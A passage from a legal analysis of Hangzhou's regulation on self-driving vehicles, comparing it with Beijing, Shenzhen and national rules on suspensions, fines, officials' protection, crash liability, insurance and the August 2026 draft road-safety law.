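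Beijing's regulation has a similar limit. Its Article 39 also requires companies to let users look up data on a crash or fault that happened while they were using the car. Hangzhou requires companies to keep crash data for a year but gives passengers and injured people no express right to see it.

Self-driving cars measure roads and buildings in detail, which can count as surveying under Chinese law. Article 41 of Beijing's regulation requires a company that uses its cars for surveying to have a mapping qualification or a qualified partner, and to prevent unqualified outsiders from using its cars to collect geographic data. Hangzhou has no equivalent article, but national surveying law still applies there.

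### Suspension and termination

Articles 29 and 30 let the economy department suspend a company's tests or services until the company corrects the problem, or terminate them.

| | Grounds for suspension | Grounds for termination |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Driving outside the declared times, roads or activities; not displaying a plate or tag; breaking the rules on passengers or goods | Driving without confirmation, a plate or a tag; hiding facts or filing false papers |
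| Vehicle | No longer matching the declaration; an unreported software or hardware change; a major systemic defect or failure to meet requirements in road tests | A major safety risk, or harm to national or public security |
| Data | Not uploading data to the city platform; not sending or keeping fault and crash records; not filing a crash analysis; a cybersecurity or data-security incident | None specific to data |
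| Crashes and faults | Not responding promptly to a fault, violation or crash | A crash involving death, serious injury or similar harm, if the company bears main or full responsibility |
| Correction | Not applicable | Refusing to correct a problem, or still falling short afterwards |

Both articles also include any other grounds set out in laws and regulations. Neither specifies whether an order applies to one vehicle or the whole fleet, or how soon a company can apply again after termination.

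After a serious crash, Article 24 requires only the vehicle involved to be taken out of operation. The department can terminate the activity once the company is found mainly or fully responsible. Until then, the rest of the fleet may continue unless officials find another ground for stopping it, such as a major systemic defect. Shanghai's 2026 measures require a company to suspend the relevant activities immediately after a crash that causes injury or death, without waiting for a decision on responsibility.

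The draft Road Traffic Safety Law of August 2026 would let national authorities order a manufacturer to suspend or stop the use of a self-driving system that endangers traffic. This power would be broader than Hangzhou's, because the city can act only within its own area, even if the same software runs in other cities.

### Fines in the three cities

Articles 29 and 30 of Hangzhou's regulation set no fines. If a company has broken another law, Article 30 leaves the punishment to the department responsible for that law. China's Administrative Penalty Law allows local regulations to create fines, so Hangzhou could have included some.

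| | Hangzhou | Shenzhen, 2022 text | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of crash data | At least one year | At least 30 days | No period in the regulation |
| Public reporting | Optional yearly evaluation of companies | No annual report | Compulsory annual report |
| Driving without permission | Termination | Seizure of the vehicle and a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for tests or demonstrations | Confiscation of illegal income and a possible fine of 30,000 to 100,000 yuan for road application pilots |

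An established robotaxi company could lose more in fares during a long suspension than it would pay under Shenzhen's maximum fine. But an order to stop is a weak penalty for a company that never had permission, because it only ends something the company was not entitled to do. Fines would be most useful against companies like this.

Beijing also fines pilot operators 10,000 to 30,000 yuan if they fail to maintain their vehicles or provide qualified safety staff and then refuse to correct the problem. Fines this small are unlikely to worry a large company, but Beijing can end the pilot if poor maintenance has serious consequences.

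### Protection for officials who make mistakes

Article 31 of Hangzhou's regulation protects departments and individual officials from a "negative evaluation" for mistakes in supervising self-driving vehicles. The protection applies only if they violated no legal prohibition or duty, followed lawful procedures, worked diligently and sought no private gain. They must also have made up for losses, removed the bad effects or prevented harm. The article does not exempt anyone from criminal liability or prevent an injured person from claiming compensation.

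Without this protection, officials could damage their careers by approving a test that goes wrong, while gaining little from one that succeeds. Their safest choice would be to refuse applications or keep asking for more evidence. The last condition also gives them a reason to act on a mistake instead of hiding it.

The argument against protecting officials from criticism is that the economy department both promotes and supervises the industry, so it already has a reason to approve applications, and the protection could make it less careful. "Diligently" is also a vague test, and the article names no outside body to decide whether an official has met it.

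The protection is easier to justify for difficult judgements than for inaction. An official who approves a car after a proper expert review may reasonably miss a rare fault. But Article 29 directs the department to suspend a company that fails to upload its data, so an official who knowingly ignored such a failure would probably breach a duty and lose the protection.

More published information would make it easier to judge how well officials do this work. The 2025 measures allow the city to commission yearly evaluations of companies and publish the results, but do not require it. They require the police and economy department to regularly publish information on how districts supervise functional unmanned vehicles. Beijing's regulation requires the city to publish an annual report on the use of self-driving cars, including its effects on traffic and travel, but does not expressly require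 crash figures.

### The national safety standard from July 2027

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. The central government approved it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver, according to the industry ministry's announcement, *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). Hangzhou's general test lists the situations a vehicle must handle but does not set an overall level of safety.

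The standard also specifies when and how a vehicle must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which Hangzhou's rules do not. A Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver is able to take over. Manufacturers must manage safety from design to use on the road, and inspectors will check their safety files and test the vehicles on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The standard also covers remote assistance, according to the technology news site TechNode.

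The standard applies to vehicles in categories M and N, which are motor vehicles with at least four wheels that carry passengers or goods. It covers robotaxis, buses and lorries, but not automated parking or Level 2 driver assistance. The announcement does not mention functional unmanned vehicles. They appear to fall outside the standard unless the state classifies them as M or N vehicles, so Hangzhou's own conditions will remain especially important for them. The draft Road Traffic Safety Law would direct central departments to write separate rules for these vehicles.

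It is less clear how the standard will affect prototypes in road tests. Hangzhou's test cars must meet national conditions, but the standard requires manufacturers to road-test cars during development. If a car had to meet the full standard before its first road test, its manufacturer could not complete those tests on public roads.

### Incidents and enforcement in Hangzhou

There appear to be no public reports of a crash involving a vehicle under Hangzhou's regulation, or of a suspension or termination under Articles 29 and 30. This is weak evidence of safety. The regulation requires the economy department to tell the district about a suspension or termination, but does not require it to tell the public. It is also unclear whether the city has published any of the yearly evaluations that the 2025 measures allow.

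Recent local incident reports concern driver assistance in private cars. *开启“智驾”后车辆却突然冲进了绿化带* (骆 and 李, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026, a car at a motorway service area in Hangzhou misidentified the service road as the motorway, accelerated and hit a roadside planting strip. The driver was unhurt, and the police penalised him for distracted driving. The drunk man who slept in the back seat received a short jail term and a fine for dangerous driving.

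The Wuhan failure led China to suspend robotaxi authorisations for several months before allowing them again in July 2026 (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). The suspension may explain why CaoCao began its driverless tests in Hangzhou about three months after receiving permission.

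## Who answers for a violation or a crash

Article 27 of Hangzhou's regulation covers whom the police should penalise when a self-driving vehicle breaks a traffic rule. Article 28 gives a general test for the police to decide who was at fault for a crash. The regulation leaves compensation for the injured to national law.

This follows from the limits on city lawmaking, since the basic rules of civil liability must be set by national statute. Hangzhou had more freedom to set rules on penalties. Article 114 of the national Road Traffic Safety Law already lets the police penalise a vehicle's owner or manager on camera evidence, so the city could apply penalties to the owner or manager of a driverless vehicle without creating a new kind of penalty.

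### Penalties and the remote operator

Under Article 27, the police may deal with a vehicle's driver or safety operator under the law. If the vehicle has neither, they may deal with its owner or manager. The article sets no fines. Under national law, a driver faces a fine of 20 to 200 yuan for an ordinary driving offence and heavier penalties for some others.

The article is harder to apply to a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat and an operator in a control room. Under the regulation's definition, a safety operator can be outside the car if they are able to take it over from the cloud. Read literally, this definition covers the control-room operator, so the police may penalise that person for a red light that the software ran.

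Article 23, on emergencies, refers to an "accompanying" safety operator, while Article 27 omits the word. The police could argue that the omission was deliberate. The operator could reply that both articles distinguish between vehicles with and without someone on board. The operator's reading makes better sense of the regulation. Every driverless Level 4 car has a remote operator by default, so the rule on owners and managers would hardly ever apply to robotaxis under the literal reading.

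The literal reading works even less well when one person monitors several cars. If an operator is watching five robotaxis and two of them run red lights at different junctions within a few seconds, the operator may not have time to take over even one. A human driver gets six penalty points for running a red light and has to retrain and pass a test after reaching 12. Hangzhou's regulation has no rule on points, but if the police treated the operator as the driver of both cars, two software errors would be enough to require the operator to retrain and take the test.

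Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law generally rules out a penalty for anyone who can prove they were not at fault. An operator who received no warning should be able to use this defence, but the logs that would prove it belong to the employer. An operator who ignored a takeover request for half a minute would have a much weaker case. Personal penalties are reasonable for that kind of neglect, but they do little about faulty software, which only the company or its supplier can fix.

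### Fault and evidence

Under Article 28, responsibility for a crash depends on how much each party's actions contributed to it and how serious their fault was. This is almost the same as the existing test in Article 91 of the State Council's regulations implementing the traffic law, and Hangzhou did not adapt it for self-driving vehicles.

The test works well enough for the cyclist in a crash, but what counts as the fault of a self-driving car is less clear. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told 刘言 (2026), in *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*, that rules that assume a driver, manual driving and driver error need to change. He said it makes little sense to look for fault in a driver when the system is driving.

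The police could check the car's behaviour against the traffic rules and attribute any breach to the company. They could also examine the company's decisions, such as keeping a car in service after a sensor fault. These approaches can give different results. A car might obey every rule but brake later than a careful human driver would, and Article 28 gives no guidance on whether that counts as fault.

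Much of the evidence will come from the vehicle. Article 6 allows verified data from the city platform and other platforms to be used as evidence of traffic violations and of responsibility for crashes. The police also receive the car's 90-second recording. Verification matters because the company's equipment produces most of these data, and the company has an interest in the result.

Beijing's regulation has no fault test of its own. Article 31 directs the police to handle violations and crashes under national rules. Companies must provide evidence and, if a department asks, a crash analysis. The people involved may settle a crash themselves if it caused only slight property damage and they agree on what happened. Hangzhou's Article 24 makes no such exception, so a company has to call the police even for a minor crash.

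### Shenzhen's rules for registered cars

Articles 50 to 55 of Shenzhen's regulation, as passed in 2022, go further. If a car has a driver, the police penalise the driver for a violation, and the driver pays compensation when the car's side is responsible for a crash. If a fully automatic car has no driver, the owner and manager bear both responsibilities instead, but they receive no penalty points.

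Whoever has paid may claim from the manufacturer or seller under Article 54 if a defect caused the damage. The injured person can therefore pursue someone local and easy to identify, without first proving that the software was defective. But a driver who properly relied on the system may have to pay first and then claim from the carmaker. The 2022 wording applied the driverless rules only to "fully automatic" cars, although Level 4 cars may now run without a driver too.

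| | Hangzhou pilots | Registered cars in Shenzhen, 2022 text | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the penalty | Driver or safety operator; otherwise owner or manager | Driver; owner and manager of a fully automatic car without a driver | Left to national rules |
| Fault for a crash | Each party's contribution and degree of fault | No separate test; recorded data are an important basis | Left to national rules |
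| Who compensates | No rule | Driver; owner and manager of a fully automatic car without a driver | No rule |
| Claim against the maker | No rule | Available after paying, if there was a defect | No rule |
| Insurance | Compulsory and other related cover, for cars only | Compulsory and third-party cover, plus passenger cover for cars carrying people | Compulsory, carrier's liability and supplementary cover |

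The Shenzhen and Hangzhou rules in this table cover different vehicles and activities. Article 50 limits Shenzhen's rules to lawfully registered cars, while Hangzhou's cover only tests and pilots. Shenzhen's Article 19 refers violations and crashes during tests and demonstrations to the authorities' rules on those activities. The fair comparison is between the rules for pilots in the two cities, which differ much less. Both build on the 2021 national rules, which leave compensation to ordinary law.

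### A driverless car hits a cyclist

Suppose a driverless robotaxi in a Hangzhou pilot turns right across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist who had priority. The cyclist's losses total 300,000 yuan, made up of 60,000 for medical care, 238,000 for disability and lost income, and 2,000 for the bicycle.

The police could penalise the company for the violation as the car's owner or manager. On a literal reading of Article 27, they could penalise the remote operator instead. Under Article 28, they would probably find the car's side fully responsible.

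When a self-driving vehicle hits a cyclist, compensation follows Article 76 of the national traffic law. The compulsory insurer pays first, and the "motor vehicle side" pays the rest if the cyclist was not at fault. It pays less if the cyclist was at fault, but it can owe up to 10% even when it was not at fault itself, unless the cyclist caused the crash on purpose. The cyclist therefore doesn't need to show what went wrong in the software.

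Under the limits set in September 2020, the compulsory insurer would pay 18,000 yuan for medical costs, 180,000 for disability and 2,000 for property, leaving 100,000 yuan uncovered. The 2021 national rules require each test car to have at least five million yuan of accident liability insurance or an equivalent guarantee, which should cover the rest.

The amounts change with fault:

| Finding | Compulsory insurer | Company or its other insurer |
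|---|---|---|
| Car's side fully at fault | 200,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Both at fault, with a court setting the company's share at 60% | 200,000 yuan | 60,000 yuan |
| Only the cyclist at fault | Up to 19,900 yuan | Up to about 28,000 yuan |

The company running the service is the natural "motor vehicle side". Under Article 1209 of the Civil Code, when someone other than the owner is using a vehicle, the user is liable, and the owner is liable only for its own fault. A passenger in the back seat doesn't control the car, so it would be odd to treat them as the user. If the remote operator made a mistake, the employer is liable under Article 1191 and can recover the money from the operator only if the operator acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

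The cyclist could also claim against the manufacturer or seller for a defective product, but this is harder because the cyclist would have to prove a defect and that it caused the injury. The Product Quality Law also excuses a manufacturer that has not put the product into circulation. A company that built its own prototype and never sold it might use that defence against a product claim, but it would still be liable as the motor vehicle side.

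If the same crash involved a registered, fully automatic car in Shenzhen, the police would penalise the owner and manager, who would also owe whatever the insurers didn't cover. The owner and manager could then claim from the manufacturer if the car was defective. The result for the cyclist is almost the same as in Hangzhou. It differs more for the liable party, who in Shenzhen could be a private owner rather than a robotaxi company.

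Passengers have a separate claim under Article 823 of the Civil Code, which makes a carrier liable for a passenger's injury unless the passenger's own health, intent or gross negligence caused it. The article also covers passengers the carrier lets ride free. The company's risk warning to passengers does not remove the claim, because the Civil Code voids contract terms that exclude liability for personal injury.

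### A delivery vehicle hits the same cyclist

If a small delivery vehicle causes the crash, the cyclist could be much worse off. Under Article 18, the vehicle follows the rules for non-motor vehicles, which determine where and how it drives but not necessarily who pays after a crash.

If the delivery vehicle also counts as a non-motor vehicle for compensation, Article 76's protection for cyclists does not apply. The cyclist would generally have to prove that the company was at fault, using data that the company holds. There may also be no compulsory insurer to pay the first 200,000 yuan, because Article 22 expressly requires insurance only for intelligent connected cars.

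Hangzhou partly fills this gap by requiring the company to be able to pay for injury and damage, but Article 10 sets no minimum sum and does not require insurance. A company that looked solvent when it applied might be unable to pay after a serious crash later. Article 22 encourages insurers to develop suitable products but does not require delivery companies to buy them.

National definitions point towards treating the delivery vehicle as a motor vehicle. The traffic law defines a motor vehicle broadly, as a powered wheeled vehicle that carries people or goods or does special work on the road. Powered vehicles can count as non-motor vehicles if their speed, weight and size meet the relevant national standards, as electric bicycles do. Hangzhou's draft guide allows delivery vehicles a total mass of up to 1,300 kilograms, far more than that of an electric bicycle.

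A court could therefore apply Article 76 even though the vehicle was in a bicycle lane, because national laws and administrative regulations take precedence over Hangzhou's Article 18. The company might then have to pay what a compulsory insurer would have paid, although it could object that no insurer would sell it such a policy. No crash under the regulation has been publicly reported, so Hangzhou's courts seem not to have had to decide the question.

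The category also affects fines. Under current national law, the driver of a non-motor vehicle pays 5 to 50 yuan for an ordinary offence, while a car driver pays 20 to 200 yuan. Article 27 lets the police deal with a delivery vehicle's safety operator, owner or manager, but it does not specify which scale applies.

### The national draft of August 2026

A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would change who answers for violations. The State Council submitted it to the national Standing Committee on 25 August 2026. The draft has a separate chapter on self-driving cars, which it defines as cars that perform the whole driving task in place of a driver under set conditions.

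If such a car breaks a traffic rule while its self-driving function is active, the manufacturer or importer is responsible, as 吴为 (2026) reported in *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律*. A manufacturer that believes the function didn't contribute to the violation has to prove it. When the function is off, or the car has only driver assistance, the ordinary rules apply, so the drunk man who slept in the back of his car in Hangzhou would still be responsible.

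The draft's rule conflicts with Article 27 of Hangzhou's regulation. Hangzhou lets the police penalise the driver of a Level 3 car in self-driving mode, while the draft holds the manufacturer responsible. For a driverless robotaxi, responsibility would move from the company that runs the service to the company that built the car. These are often different companies, and a third may have written the software. The draft's rule names manufacturers and importers but not software suppliers, so these companies would have to divide the cost by contract.

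However, the rule may not apply to cars in Hangzhou's pilot programs. Under the draft, a self-driving car has to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules and be registered before it can use the road, but cars in the pilots run on temporary plates. Unless the final law specifies whether Article 27 applies to these cars, companies and the police could disagree.

The size of the penalty is uncertain too. The draft's general fine for driving offences is 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 yuan in serious cases, but it applies to drivers, owners and managers rather than manufacturers. Fines this small would mean little to a carmaker, even for thousands of violations, and the authorities' power to suspend a dangerous system would matter far more.

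The draft leaves compensation much less settled. Answering for a violation means dealing with the police, and it does not by itself make the manufacturer liable to an injured cyclist. The unofficial *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving* lists no rule in the self-driving chapter on who compensates crash victims. The general articles on crashes would presumably still apply, so the company using the car would pay first, much as it does now.

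The draft would require compulsory insurance for self-driving cars and leave the details to the State Council, which could decide who has to buy the policy and whether the insurer can recover its money from the manufacturer. 吴为 also reports that the draft would widen the use of the public fund that pays some victims' costs in advance. This could help an injured person while the companies argue over responsibility.

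Applying even a clear rule on manufacturers requires knowing whether the system was driving. 刘曦 raises the case of a system that switches off in the last second before a crash and asks the driver to take over. That leaves the driver almost no time to react, and at 50 km/h the car travels about 14 metres in that second. If responsibility depended only on whether the function was active at the moment of impact, the driver could be held responsible for a situation that the system created.

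Ji Xuehong, the car-industry researcher who called for tamper-proof data, told 刘曦 that naming who is responsible is only the first step. He wants rules on recording whether the system was active, when the driver took over, how fast the car was going and what signals it sent to components such as the brakes. These records could also protect the carmaker if a driver ignored a warning or used the system outside its limits. Ji also argues that the side with more information, usually the carmaker, should bear more of the burden of proof.

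The draft partly adopts this approach by making manufacturers prove that a violation was unrelated to self-driving. It also lets the police obtain a car's data after a crash and requires them to use qualified experts for any technical examination. But the reported burden of proof concerns violations, so a cyclist seeking compensation from a manufacturer for a defect might still have to prove the defect.

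The public could comment on the draft revision of China's road-safety law until 26 September 2026 (MLex, *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles*, 2026). To become law, the draft needs further review and the votes of more than half of the Standing Committee's members (安丽敏, *道交法修订草案新增专章规定 自动驾驶汽车正走进现实*, 2026). CCTV News still described it as a draft on 26 October (*技术、法规、安全同步发力 我国自动驾驶发展跑出产业化加速度*, 2026), and there appear to be no reports of a second reading since.
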